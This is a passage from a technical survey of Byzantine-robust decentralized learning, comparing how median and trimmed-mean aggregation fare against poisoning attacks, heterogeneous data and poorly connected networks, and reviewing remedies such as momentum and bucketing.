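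The two attacks also differ in how their effects build up. Ordinary IPM changes direction whenever noise changes the sign of the honest average, whereas ALIE, as Baruch and colleagues define it, pushes each parameter the same way in every round. This may be one reason ALIE did more damage than IPM in the experiments of Guerraoui and colleagues. They used a server with 15 participants, three or six of them Byzantine, and tested the median among other rules. Their honest participants also added privacy noise to their gradients, which increases σ and so lets ALIE shift its values further without standing out.

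## Experiments on agreement between nodes

An accuracy curve combines the effects of learning, agreement and attacks. He et al. ran two experiments that isolate agreement. In the first, the nodes have nothing to learn and only need to agree on a number. In the second, they train ordinary image classifiers with no attackers present. The trimmed mean did not produce agreement in either experiment. The coordinate-wise median also failed in the first and was not tested in the second.

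### Four nodes and one number

Four honest nodes hold the values 0, 0, 200 and 200. Each value is 100 away from the average of 100, so the mean squared error starts at 10,000. Two Byzantine nodes are linked to the two honest nodes in the middle. They run the dissensus attack, which pushes a node away from its honest neighbours, at the low strength ε = 0.05. Each node sets $b$ to the actual number of its Byzantine neighbours, which gives the trimmed mean an advantage it would not have in practice.

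He and colleagues repeated the test with many different link weights, which change the spectral gap γ and the total weight δ (from 0.05 to 0.5) of a node's Byzantine neighbours. All the resulting networks are poorly connected. In the best-connected one, γ is about 0.03, and gossip averaging without attackers would need 75 rounds to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the consensus distance. In the worst-connected one, it would need about 460,000 rounds.

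The median and the trimmed mean performed identically. Neither brought the nodes closer together, even with the smallest δ and the largest γ.

One node's update shows why. Take the middle node that holds 0. One of its honest neighbours holds 0 and the other holds 200. Suppose it also has one Byzantine neighbour and all links have equal weight. The attacker then sends

$$0 - 0.05 \times \big((0 - 0) + (200 - 0)\big) = -10.$$

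The node now has four values, −10, 0, 0 and 200. The median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean with $b = 1$, which drops −10 and 200. The middle node that holds 200 keeps its value for the same reason. The two outer nodes also keep theirs, because each has only one neighbour, which holds the same value. No node changes its value in this round or any later one, so the error stays at 10,000.

The attack contributes very little to this. Without the attacker, the node's values would be 0, 0 and 200, and their median would still be 0. The plain average of the four values is 47.5, so an undefended node would move a long way towards the other side. With ε = 0.05, the attackers cancel only 5% of the step that a middle node would take under gossip averaging. The attackers affect the trimmed mean mainly because their presence sets $b$ to 1, whereas with $b = 0$ the trimmed mean would be the plain average.

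The starting values matter too, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the four nodes hold 0, 60, 140 and 200 instead, with no attackers, and use the median. The middle nodes stay at 60 and 140, because each is the middle of the three values it combines. The outer nodes combine only two values, whose median is their average, so they gradually move to 60 and 140. The consensus distance falls from 5,800 to 1,600 and stops there, with the nodes split into two groups.

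He et al. also tested versions of both rules that use link weights. The weighted median did no better than the ordinary one. A weighted median adds up the weights from the smallest value upwards and returns the value at which the sum reaches half of the total weight. The value 200 can therefore affect the middle node only if the one link that delivers it carries at least half of the total weight.

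The weighted trimmed mean did better than the other three but worse than ClippedGossip, especially when γ was small and δ was large. This may be because trimming by weight does not always remove a whole model. If a node trims 10% of the total weight at each end, a neighbour with 30% keeps some influence even if its value is the most extreme.

### Two groups with the same kind of data

The second experiment uses the dumbbell network, here with ten nodes on each side of the single link. All 20 nodes are honest. In the first version, the nodes train VGG-11, a standard image-recognition model, on IID data from CIFAR-10.

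He et al. compared the trimmed mean with the geometric median, which treats each model as a single point and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the models received. To check whether nodes agreed, they averaged the models within each group and over all 20 nodes, then measured the accuracy of each average. Under both rules, the group averages exceeded 80% accuracy, close to the results with gossip averaging, but the average over all nodes was below 30%. Under ClippedGossip, the overall average was at least as accurate as the group averages.

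No node uses the model with accuracy below 30%. Each node uses its own model, which is close to its group's average and so probably about as accurate as that average. The low figure shows that the two groups' parameters are incompatible, which can happen even when two networks give exactly the same answers. For example, a network could have one input $x$ and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an outgoing weight, and the network adds the two results. If both weights are 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, the output is $x$. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output. But averaging the original network with the swapped one makes every weight zero, so the output is always 0.

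The nodes failed to agree in this experiment, but individual nodes did not suffer a comparable loss of accuracy. They lost some of the benefit of cooperation because each group learned almost entirely from its own half of the data.

With IID data, the other group's model becomes an outlier only as the groups drift apart, and both rules then limit how strongly it can pull them back together. The node at the end of the link combines 11 models, ten of them from its own group. Suppose that for some parameter these ten values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the eleventh value is far above them. The median moves up by 0.12σ on average, and a trimmed mean with $b=1$ by 0.17σ, however large the gap between the groups is. A plain average moves by one eleventh of the gap, so its pull grows as the groups move apart, reaching 9σ when the gap is 100σ. The fixed pull of the median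 and trimmed mean may be too weak for a neural network, where two groups that have drifted apart also compute different gradients and can move toward different solutions.

It is unclear how much the nodes trimmed. In their general settings, He and colleagues tie the trim count to the attackers' weight, which is zero here, so the nodes would trim nothing. But the trimmed mean's results were so different from those of gossip averaging that the nodes must have trimmed at least one value at each end. Trimming is a realistic precaution, since there is no way to rule out attackers in advance. The experiment therefore measures how much this precaution worsens the results when there are no attackers. A node with $b=0$ would avoid this loss.

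### Two groups with different digits

The failure reduces accuracy far more when the groups need each other's data. In the second version, the nodes train a small network on MNIST for 900 rounds. One group has only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. The reported accuracy is that of the first group's average model on all ten digits.

The trimmed mean, the geometric median and Mozi all reached only about 50%. Mozi selects models by their distance from the node's own model and their loss on the node's own data. When both groups had all ten digits, all three rules did well on MNIST, because each group could learn the whole task alone.

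The first group's accuracy was about 50% because it learned its own digits, 0 to 4, almost perfectly and learned next to nothing about the other five. Those digits make up 51.4% of the MNIST test images, so a model that recognises only them, and does so perfectly, scores 51.4%. More rounds would not help, so this is an error floor, not slow learning. The network was not too slow for the task either, since training lasted six times as long as the 149 rounds that gossip averaging needs to bring the nodes close together.

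He and colleagues give two reasons why the rules discard the other group's model: it is an outlier because the data differ, and it is outnumbered ten to one. A single parameter shows how early this starts. Each digit has an output parameter, called a bias, that raises or lowers the network's score for that digit on every image. Its gradient is the average probability that the network gives to the digit, minus the digit's share of the batch. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. Now consider the bias for the digit 7:

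1. In the first group, no batch contains a 7, so the gradient is about 0.1. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.01, the first training step lowers the bias by about 0.001 at every node.
2. In the second group, about a fifth of the images are 7s, so the gradient is about −0.1 and the step raises the bias by about 0.001. Random variation between batches of 32 images has a standard deviation of 0.0007.
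3. The first group's node at the link therefore has ten values close to −0.001 and one that is probably near 0.001. The odd value is almost certainly the largest, since a batch from the second group contains no 7s less than once in a thousand times.
4. A trimmed mean with $b = 1$ drops it, and the node keeps a value near −0.001.

The same thing happens in later rounds. The other nine nodes in the group have no neighbours outside it, so anything from outside that the node at the link drops never reaches them.

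This training run shows the same stalemate between weakly linked groups. Adding a second link at random did not raise the trimmed mean's accuracy above 50%, because the new link usually joins two nodes that had no neighbour outside their group, leaving every node with at most one.

In a further test with ten honest nodes in two groups, He and colleagues added two dissensus attackers but kept them away from the link between the groups. When the data differed, the trimmed mean and the geometric median still discarded what came over the link. ClippedGossip was the only robust rule that helped the two groups agree.

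### Which rules the experiments covered

| Experiment | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nodes, two attackers | No progress | No progress | Not tested |
| Two groups, CIFAR-10, IID | Not tested | Over 80% in each group, under 30% overall | Over 80% in each group, under 30% overall |
| Two groups, MNIST, different digits | Not tested | About 50% | About 50% |

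He and colleagues left the coordinate-wise median out of the training experiments because it usually does worse than the geometric median. The trimmed mean is a better guide to how it would have performed than the geometric median, which is a different rule. For the node at the link, the coordinate-wise median of 11 models is a trimmed mean with $b = 5$, which discards more values than $b = 1$ does. The coordinate-wise median would therefore very probably also have stayed near 50% on MNIST, although this is an inference from the mechanism.

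Each training result comes from a single run. This would be a serious weakness if the gaps were small, but they are very large, and the 50% figure matches the value expected from the mechanism.

### Similar tests since 2025

No one appears to have directly replicated either experiment, although the code has been public since 2022. epfml's *Byzantine-robust decentralized learning via self-centered clipping* (2022) contains a notebook for the four-node test and scripts for the two-group tests.

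The closest later experiment on agreement alone is by Gaucher and colleagues. They used two fully connected groups of 13 honest nodes, and each node also had eight neighbours in the other group. Each node held five parameters, one of which started near +5 in one group and near −5 in the other. The nodes communicated for 100 rounds under different attacks, with six random seeds. The experiment tested ClippedGossip and three other rules, but not the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean.

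The effect of those two rules on this network without attackers can still be calculated. Each node combines 21 models, 13 from its own group (including its own) and eight from the other. The median always falls among the 13. After one round, all nodes in a group hold the same value for the parameter on which the groups differ, and the gap between the groups has shrunk only from 10 to about 9.2, where it stays. A trimmed mean with $b=2$ keeps 11 values from the node's own group and six from the other, so the gap shrinks by about 70% per round. With $b = 8$ or more, the gap also stops shrinking. On better-connected networks, the median can therefore fail to produce agreement when a lightly trimmed mean succeeds, but on the dumbbell even the lightest trimming fails.

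Recent training experiments also suggest that robust rules can do worse than averaging when data are very heterogeneous. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, gave each of ten nodes images of a single MNIST digit, and one node trained on flipped labels. They compared gossip averaging with five robust rules, including the trimmed mean and ClippedGossip, on two networks. Gossip averaging did well on both, but on one of them, a "fan graph", all five robust rules did much worse than gossip averaging. This is consistent with the idea that robust rules discard honest but unusual models, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment without attackers, because the flipped labels also affect the result. The experiment also shows that ClippedGossip does not always avoid the problem.

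*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) studies nodes that try to agree on a gradient in each round of training. One of the algorithms, based on the geometric median, does not always converge and can leave two groups of nodes with very different gradients. In the experiments without a server, however, whether the nodes agreed within a round did not determine whether training succeeded. Rules based on the geometric median did better than rules based on the mean when data were mildly heterogeneous, and both failed when data were extremely heterogeneous. The CIFAR-10 result on the dumbbell is similar in that the groups disagreed but still learned well from IID data.

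### How common such networks are

The MNIST experiment combines two unfavourable conditions. A single link joins the two groups of nodes, and the groups have no digits in common. If ten nodes with the digits 0 to 4 and ten with the digits 5 to 9 were assigned to the two groups at random, the chance of such a complete split would be about 1 in 92,000. In nearly all other arrangements, each group would have examples of all ten digits.

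Real networks are not random, however. He et al. motivate the design with clusters of sensors and with continents that have many internal connections but few links between them, such as undersea cables. Location can also determine what data a node has, so a bottleneck and differences in data may well occur together. But these are only examples, and the experiments do not measure how many real networks have such a bottleneck.

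## Experiments with other networks, data and very few participants

The dumbbell network is an extreme case. Two earlier studies attacked nodes in better-connected networks. One was by He and colleagues (2022), and the other was *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind BRIDGE. Three studies followed in 2026. In January, Peng and colleagues compared the trimmed mean with plain averaging when some nodes train on wrong labels. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in August, and *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), which used data from four to six hospitals, appeared in November.

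The aircraft-engine and hospital studies provide evidence about combining very few models. Because they use a server, they don't show how damage spreads through a network.

| | Server | $K$ | $f$ | Trim count $b$ | Data | Attackers see honest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No | A few neighbours | Up to 2 | Tied to attackers' weight | Heterogeneous MNIST | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | No | 10 (15 in one test) | 0 to 4 | Equal to $f$ | Mostly one class per node | Yes |
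| Peng and colleagues | No | 2 to 4, or about 9 | 0 or 1 | 1 is enough | From IID to no shared classes | Not needed, since they only flip labels |
| Mitra and colleagues | Yes | 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 | 1 | Two mixes of engine faults | No, only the global model |
| Malkani | Yes | 4 or 6 | 1 or 2 | Equal to $f$ | Each hospital's own patients | Yes, for IPM and ALIE |

### Attacks on better-connected networks

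He et al. tested the trimmed mean on a small-world network, which has some random long-distance links, and on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The small-world network had ten honest nodes and the torus had nine, and each also had two attackers. The networks' spectral gaps are 0.084 and 0.131, so gossip averaging without attackers needs 27 and 17 rounds, respectively, to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the consensus distance.

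The attacks were IPM, ALIE and two simpler ones. ClippedGossip did best throughout and the geometric median came second, both ahead of the trimmed mean. The rules generally did better on the torus, as the theory predicts for a larger spectral gap. This is one of the few tests of IPM without a server, along with the BRIDGE experiment described earlier and the MNIST study by Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues, in which each node had eight neighbours. None of the three studies from 2026 applies IPM to a network.

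He and colleagues also report that ClippedGossip can still work when most neighbors of some honest nodes are Byzantine. The median and the trimmed mean offer no protection in that case.

Fang and colleagues tested the Trim attack, which is closely related to IPM, but not IPM itself. Two of them had helped design the Trim attack in 2020 to target coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. For each parameter, attackers send values just outside the range of honest values, on the side opposite to the direction training is moving the parameter. The proof of the IPM theorem uses the same strategy.

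In the main experiment, 20 nodes, each with ten neighbours, train a neural network on MNIST for 2,000 rounds. Four of the nodes are malicious. Each node applies the rule to the ten models it receives, then averages the result equally with its own model. The trim count is the true number of malicious neighbours, which a real node would not know. The table gives the highest test error among the honest nodes, averaged over ten runs. The first three columns of figures are for data in which about 80% of each node's images show one digit. The last three are for data in which each node has images of only three digits.

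| Attack | Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Average, 3 digits | Trimmed mean, 3 digits | Median, 3 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 14% | 10% | 17% | 56% |
| Flipped labels | 10% | 12% | 14% | 18% | 62% | 89% |
| Random noise | 90% | 11% | 15% | 91% | 24% | 88% |
| ALIE | 13% | 16% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Trim attack | 91% | 81% | 63% | 90% | 83% | 70% |
| Dissensus | 91% | 86% | 87% | – | – | – |

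In the main experiment, both rules cope well with noise, which ruins plain averaging, but the Trim attack and dissensus do severe damage. With only four attackers, no node can receive more than four bad models out of ten, so every honest node has an honest majority among its neighbours. The trim count is also high enough at every node. A local honest majority is therefore not enough for good training in practice, as the theory suggested.

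A node that trains alone has an error of at most 29%. Under the Trim attack, the node with the highest error would be more accurate if it trained alone.

The size of the effect is plausible given the earlier calculations for a single round. If honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two attackers among ten values can shift the median by 0.31σ, three by 0.56σ and four by 0.95σ. With attackers placed at random, about a third of the honest nodes would have three or four malicious neighbours. The standard deviation is also large here because neighbours mostly train on different digits.

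Dissensus did more damage than the single-round example with eight neighbours suggests. In that example, both rules still moved a node towards its honest neighbours. Small effects can accumulate over 2,000 rounds, and the experiment may also have used a stronger version of the attack. ALIE raised the error by only four or five percentage points. It has far fewer near-majorities to exploit with two to four attackers among ten than in the server experiment with 24 among 50.

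The Trim attack does less damage when nodes give more weight to their own models. The trimmed mean's error is 80% when a node's own model has a weight of 0.1 and 43% when the weight is 0.9. The attack also harms the median more early in training than late. The median's error is 55% if the attack runs only in the first 1,000 rounds and 38% if it runs only in the last 1,000, so early damage persists through 1,000 rounds without an attack. An attack near an optimum can more easily reverse an update, but by then the honest models have probably moved closer together, which leaves attackers less room.

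### How much the data matter

Heterogeneous data make the attack much more effective. With the same network and number of attackers, the median's error under the Trim attack rises from 32% to 63% when the share of a node's images that show one digit increases from about 50% to 80%.

With three digits per node, the median has an error of 56% even without an attack, compared with 10% for plain averaging. For any one digit, most of a node's neighbours have no examples, so the median tends to follow the models that have not learned to recognise it. The failure resembles the one on the dumbbell with different digits, but here each node has ten neighbours and there is no bottleneck. Adding links therefore does not solve the problem if most neighbours still lack the useful information.

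The trimmed mean's error without an attack is only 17%. By Fang and colleagues' definition, the trim count should be zero when no neighbour is malicious, which would make the trimmed mean a plain average. Its error differs from that of plain averaging, which suggests that the nodes still trimmed something, perhaps because they kept the trim count from the runs with attackers. The comparison with the median may therefore reflect how little the trimmed mean discards.

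Attacks did less damage on data that are naturally divided between people. On a human-activity dataset from 30 smartphone users, with 15 neighbours per node and a simple linear classifier, the Trim attack raised the worst error from 5% to 17% for the trimmed mean, from 6% to 17% for the median, and from 4% to 38% for plain averaging. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, both rules reached 26% under the same attack, compared with 53% for plain averaging. CelebA used the same network as MNIST, so better connections cannot explain why attacks did less damage on CelebA. The tasks differ in several ways, but the artificial split of MNIST by digit is a likely reason for the much greater damage on MNIST.

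### When plain averaging is safer

In the table, plain averaging is the best of the three rules when attackers only flip labels. With three digits per node, its error is 18%, compared with 62% for the trimmed mean and 89% for the median. Peng and colleagues have since given a theoretical reason for this.

A node with flipped labels still averages models like any other node. Since gossip averaging leaves the mean of all models unchanged, only the gradients move it. Suppose a share $\delta$ of all nodes has flipped labels. Let $g$ be the mean gradient of the honest nodes and $\tilde g$ that of the poisoned ones. The mean gradient of the whole network is then

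$$(1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,\tilde g = g + \delta(\tilde g-g).$$

If no poisoned gradient is further than $A$ from $g$, the error in the direction of training is at most $\delta A$. Peng and colleagues prove that the squared length of the gradient at the honest nodes' mean model falls to a floor of order $\delta^2A^2$ whatever the shape of the network, although the nodes' models take longer to agree in a poorly connected one.

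For robust rules, the floor depends on $\delta_{\max}$, the largest share of poisoned models that any honest node combines. At best it is of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest distance of an honest node's gradient from $g$. When data are very heterogeneous, $A$ and $\xi$ are similar in size, because honest gradients differ from one another about as much as poisoned ones do. Plain averaging then has the lower floor if $\delta < \delta_{\max}$. The trimmed mean's bound has an additional term because the rule can give honest nodes unequal influence, which is also the problem with BRIDGE's unknown weights.

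The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned, on three networks:

- In the "two-castle" graph, $\delta$ is 1/10 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/9. The squared shares differ by a factor of only 1.2.
- In the line graph, removing the poisoned node cuts the honest network in two.
- In the fan graph, the honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to all of them. An honest node at the end of the line combines three models, one of them poisoned, so $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/3. The squared shares differ by a factor of 11.

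Peng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST. They also trained ResNet18, a larger neural network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. With IID data, plain averaging had no advantage. All rules did well on the first two graphs, and some robust rules did better than averaging on the fan graph. When nodes had no classes in common, the trimmed mean lost much of its accuracy on the line and fan graphs, while plain averaging did best. Their theorem for robust rules does not cover the line and fan graphs because the honest nodes are too poorly connected.

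The networks and the data split both give averaging an advantage, but the three-digit results of Fang and colleagues also favour it on a network with ten neighbours per node. The type of attack is a more important limitation. The proof needs $A$ to be bounded, which holds when attackers can change only their labels. If attackers can send any model, $A$ is no longer bounded, and plain averaging fails under noise, the Trim attack and dissensus.

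### Four or six participants

With four models and $b=1$, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule. Mitra and colleagues used this case to predict how many flights a simulated aircraft engine has left before it fails. Two participants had data on engines with one type of fault, and two had data on engines with either of two types. Attackers multiplied their own model update by −10 or −2. This resembles IPM but requires no knowledge of the honest updates.

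The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error in flight cycles, averaged over five runs. For $K=6$, the trim rate of 0.25 still gives $b=1$, so the two rules differ.

| Attack | Average, $K=4$ | Both rules, $K=4$ | Average, $K=6$ | Trimmed mean, $K=6$ | Median, $K=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| One attacker, ×−2 | 73.6 | 25.3 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
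| One attacker, ×−10 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 84.0 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| Two attackers, ×−10 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 37.3 |

Both rules prevent the collapse that one attacker causes under plain averaging. But with four participants, the error is still about 25, well above the average of 17.9 that participants reach when they train alone. As in the MNIST experiment, cooperation is therefore not worthwhile, even with a rule that does much better than averaging.

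The two complete failures have different causes. Mitra and colleagues attribute the failure at $K=4$ to the two rules being identical there. The simpler explanation is that with two attackers among four, there is no honest majority, so the median must fail as well. At $K=6$ there is an honest majority, but the trimmed mean fails because it removes only one value from each end and there are two attackers. If $b$ were 2, it would be the median, with an error of 37.3.

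Where the rules did not collapse, their errors follow the order that the single-round calculation predicts. If attackers send values beyond all the honest ones, one attacker among six participants shifts the median by 0.25σ and the trimmed mean by 0.29σ. One attacker among four shifts both by 0.42σ, and two among six shift the median by 0.66σ. The corresponding errors under the ×−10 attack are 18.6, 19.5, 25.8 and 37.3. Adding two honest participants therefore helps a good deal when there is one attacker, even though honest participants were already in the majority.

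Krum was the only rule that usually withstood two attackers among four participants, with an average error of 24.0. That result depends on the attackers sending different updates, because if they sent identical ones, Krum would normally choose one of them. The attackers are described as coordinated, but they agree only to attack, and each scales its own update.

The study also tested a backdoor that made the model classify a failing engine as healthy when one sensor showed a chosen value. With four participants, the backdoor worked on 94.9% of failing engines' data under plain averaging and on 49.8% under the median and trimmed mean, while ordinary prediction error barely changed. On harder data with six operating conditions, it worked on 92.6% under the two rules. With six participants and the easier data, it worked on 18.2% under the trimmed mean and 11.6% under the median.

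### Damage from an attack and loss of honest data

When a participant turns malicious, the others lose its honest data and also face its attack. Most experiments measure only the combined effect. Malkani separates the two by repeating each experiment without the attacker. The drop in performance from the all-honest run to this control comes from losing the data, and any further drop with the attacker present comes from the attack.

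The study covers heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions in six centres. It uses simple linear models, with a fixed neural network to process the skin images. Each participant acts as the attacker in turn, and so does each pair when there are six participants. IPM with $\varepsilon=0.5$ is one of the attacks, but the results are averages over several attacks, so they do not show the effect of IPM alone.

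In the table's one-attacker results, the attacker is the largest participant. Changes are in points on a 100-point scale, which measures accuracy for heart disease and skin lesions and, for breast cancer, how well the model ranks patients by risk.

| Data and attacker | Cause of change | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Cleveland ($K=4$) | Lost data | −8.2 | −19.1 | −19.1 |
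| | Attack | −7.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Breast cancer, US Northeast ($K=6$) | Lost data | −3.8 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| | Attack | −18.8 | −4.7 | −3.6 |
| Skin lesions, centre 0 ($K=6$) | Lost data | −10.6 | −9.1 | −7.5 |
| | Attack | −8.5 | −2.3 | −3.8 |

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean both greatly reduce the damage from the attack itself. In the heart disease data, nearly all of the loss remains when Cleveland is simply absent. In a conventional experiment, that loss would have looked like a failure of the rule under attack.

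But "lost data" probably includes a loss caused by the median rule as well as the loss of Cleveland's data. Plain averaging loses only 8.2 points when Cleveland is absent. The control still assumes one attacker, so it takes the median of the three remaining hospitals, which can discard much of what each has learned. In total, the median loses 18.8 points when Cleveland attacks, compared with 15.4 for averaging.

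The distinction may also explain part of the aircraft-engine result. One attacker among four participants raised the error there from 16.7 to about 25, even under the robust rules. The attacker was one of only two participants with data on the second type of fault, so only one of the three honest participants had such data. The median could then treat that participant as an outlier. Mitra and colleagues did not run a control without the attacker, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the increase came from this.

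With two attackers among six participants, the trimmed mean with $b=2$ becomes the median, and the protection is weaker. For skin lesions, attacks by pairs that include centre 0 lower performance by 6.9 points with the median and 12.0 with averaging, beyond the effect of the lost data. For breast cancer, attacks by pairs that include the Northeast lower it by 11.8 and 22.0 points, so the median roughly halves the damage in both cases.

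The rules can also lower the score when every hospital is honest. Defending against one attacker reduces the skin-lesion score from 49.6 with plain averaging to 46.5 with the trimmed mean and 44.3 with the median. The breast-cancer score falls from 82.0 to 80.5 and 79.2, respectively. For heart disease, however, with only four participants, both rules score 72.8, compared with 70.9 for averaging.

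The median gives less influence to participants whose updates are unusual, whether they are small or large. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, had about half the influence that an equal share would give it. The same was true of the largest centre in the skin-lesion data.

Malkani tested a hidden attack that can exploit the same tendency. It is a version of ALIE that sends values one standard deviation below the honest average, because the original formula gives a shift of zero for one attacker among four or six participants. On heart disease data, the attack lowered the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points under the median and by 0.3 points under plain averaging. The average accuracy over all hospitals showed little of this drop.

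Weighting hospitals by the amount of data they hold can weaken protection against an attack. One hospital, centre 0, has 53.4% of the skin-lesion training images, so a weighted median always returns its values, and the other five hospitals have almost no influence. If centre 0 attacks, accuracy falls to about 12%. A weighted trimmed mean avoided this because it first trimmed by the number of hospitals and then applied the weights only to the remaining values. The same problem can occur in a network if one link carries more than half of a node's total weight.

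### Real data on simulated networks

None of these five studies trained models in a working federated system. Fang and colleagues treated each smartphone user as a node but ran the experiments on four graphics processors. Mitra and colleagues ran all participants on one computer and used simulated engines. Malkani's patient data come from real hospitals through a public benchmark. The seven medical datasets in that benchmark have between two and six participants, which shows that very small $K$ is realistic.

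Fang and colleagues' most realistic test of network conditions gave each node a 20% chance of being offline in any round. Offline nodes kept training locally and could reconnect in the next round. Without any attack, the worst error on MNIST rose from 11% to 27% for the trimmed mean and from 14% to 24% for the median, while plain averaging stayed at 10%. A node that misses a round drifts towards its own data, so its neighbours may discard more of its model when it returns.

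When the attackers sent random noise, the error rose to 90% under both rules, compared with 11% and 15% on the fixed network. This could be because some nodes temporarily lost their honest majority. If a node has seven honest and three malicious neighbours, each offline 20% of the time, honest models are not a majority of those it receives in about 2% of rounds, or 38 of 2,000. With six honest and four malicious neighbours, this happens in 18% of rounds. The reported error is that of the worst-off node, so a single node in this position could produce the 90% figure.

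## Experiments that modify the two rules

The median and the trimmed mean have several suspected weaknesses: gradient noise makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones, heterogeneous data make honest models look like outliers, sparse networks give each node too little information, and both rules discard extreme values. If one of these weaknesses causes poor results, removing it should improve them. Researchers have tried many changes meant to do this, but they often made several at once and sometimes tested them only with a central server.

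### Momentum

With momentum, a node trains on a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_i^{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,m_i^t + \lambda\, g_i(x_i^t)$$

Replacing each node's gradient with an exponential moving average $m_i$, in which the newest gradient has weight λ, reduces noise. If the model changes slowly, the variance of $m_i$ is $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$ times that of a single gradient, so λ = 0.1 lowers the standard deviation from σ to 0.23σ. Two attackers among eight can then shift the median by 0.10σ instead of 0.42σ, which is too little to reverse a gradient of, for example, 0.2σ. Each node only has to store one extra vector, but the average responds late when the gradient changes.

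Momentum does not reduce the effect of heterogeneity, because each node's running average still settles around that node's own expected gradient. For ClippedGossip with momentum, He and colleagues prove an error floor that depends on the heterogeneity $\zeta^2$ but not on σ. In the error bound in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), momentum likewise shrinks the noise terms but not the term with ζ.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) applies the running average twice, which roughly halves the variance again. A second version also computes each batch's gradient at the previous model and uses the difference to cancel noise. This doubles the gradient computations, but halving the final gradient then takes 8 times as many rounds instead of 16. Both versions still have an error floor proportional to $\kappa\zeta^2$.

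The experiments use a server with 20 participants, eight of them Byzantine, and test four attacks, including inner product manipulation (IPM). If honest values are normally distributed, that many attackers can shift the median by 0.95 standard deviations, so noise matters a great deal. With the coordinate-wise median and other rules, both versions reduced the training loss faster than three earlier methods, one of which uses ordinary momentum.

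The effect of momentum is harder to judge from experiments without a server. Gaucher and colleagues used momentum with every rule they tested, because earlier work had found it essential for robustness, so their comparison does not isolate its effect. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues also trained with momentum throughout, and the IPM attack still lowered the median's accuracy.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, first measured how much heterogeneity alone harms the median on a server. They trained on a version of MNIST in which some digits are much rarer than others, with 20 honest participants and no attackers. The median reached 97.7% accuracy with IID data but 80.4% with heterogeneous data, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. With heterogeneous data, the model trained with the median learned only the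 most common digits. Larger batches would not have helped, because they reduce noise but do not make the participants' data more alike.

The "mimic" attack exploits differences between participants' data. All Byzantine participants copy one honest participant, so there is no outlier to detect. With five attackers among 25 participants and heterogeneous data, accuracy was 64.3% with the median and 92.7% with plain averaging.

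Their remedy, bucketing, has three steps:

1. Shuffle the $K$ models at random.
2. Divide them into groups of $s$ and average each group.
3. Apply the median or another robust rule to the group averages.

Suppose eight honest nodes hold 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 for some parameter. The median is 0, although the average is 0.375. If the node first averages the values in random pairs, the minority's values affect the result, because the median of the four pair averages is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the shuffle, and 0.39 on average.

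Bucketing divides the variance of honest inputs by $s$, but it weakens protection because one malicious model spoils its whole group, which can multiply the share of bad inputs by $s$. This is a serious problem for a node with few neighbours. With two attackers among eight models, random pairs put the attackers in different groups 86% of the time. Two of the four group averages are then bad, so the honest averages are no longer a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues' formula for $s$ avoids this by setting $s = 1$ in this case, which means no bucketing.

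With one attacker among eight, most pairs contain only honest values. But if the honest values are normally distributed, an extreme attack shifts the median of the pair means by 0.30σ, compared with 0.18σ without bucketing. Bucketing therefore helps when honest values form clusters, but it is not a general defence against IPM.

He and colleagues tried bucketing without a server, on the dumbbell network with different digits in each group and no attackers. Bucketing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy above 50%, though not to the level of ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only one percentage point, and Mozi's accuracy hardly changed. The trimmed mean probably improved because pairing halves the distance between the outside model and the rest, but shrinks the random spread only by a factor of 1.4. The outside model is then less of an outlier, so fewer of its parameters are trimmed.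 This result supports the explanation that trimming fails on the dumbbell because it discards the other group's model.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces variance only on average, and that an unlucky shuffle can leave the rule with bad inputs. Their nearest-neighbour mixing is deterministic. It replaces each of the $K$ models with the average of the $K-f$ models closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. This requires an estimate of $f$ and the distance between every pair of models (28 distances for eight models).

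In the earlier example, three honest values are −1, three are 1, and two attackers send 1. The honest average is 0 and the median is 1. After mixing, each 1 becomes 0.67 and each −1 becomes 0, so the median falls to 0.67, closer to the honest average. The trimmed mean with $b = 2$, which already has the best possible worst-case constant, is 0.5 both before and after mixing.

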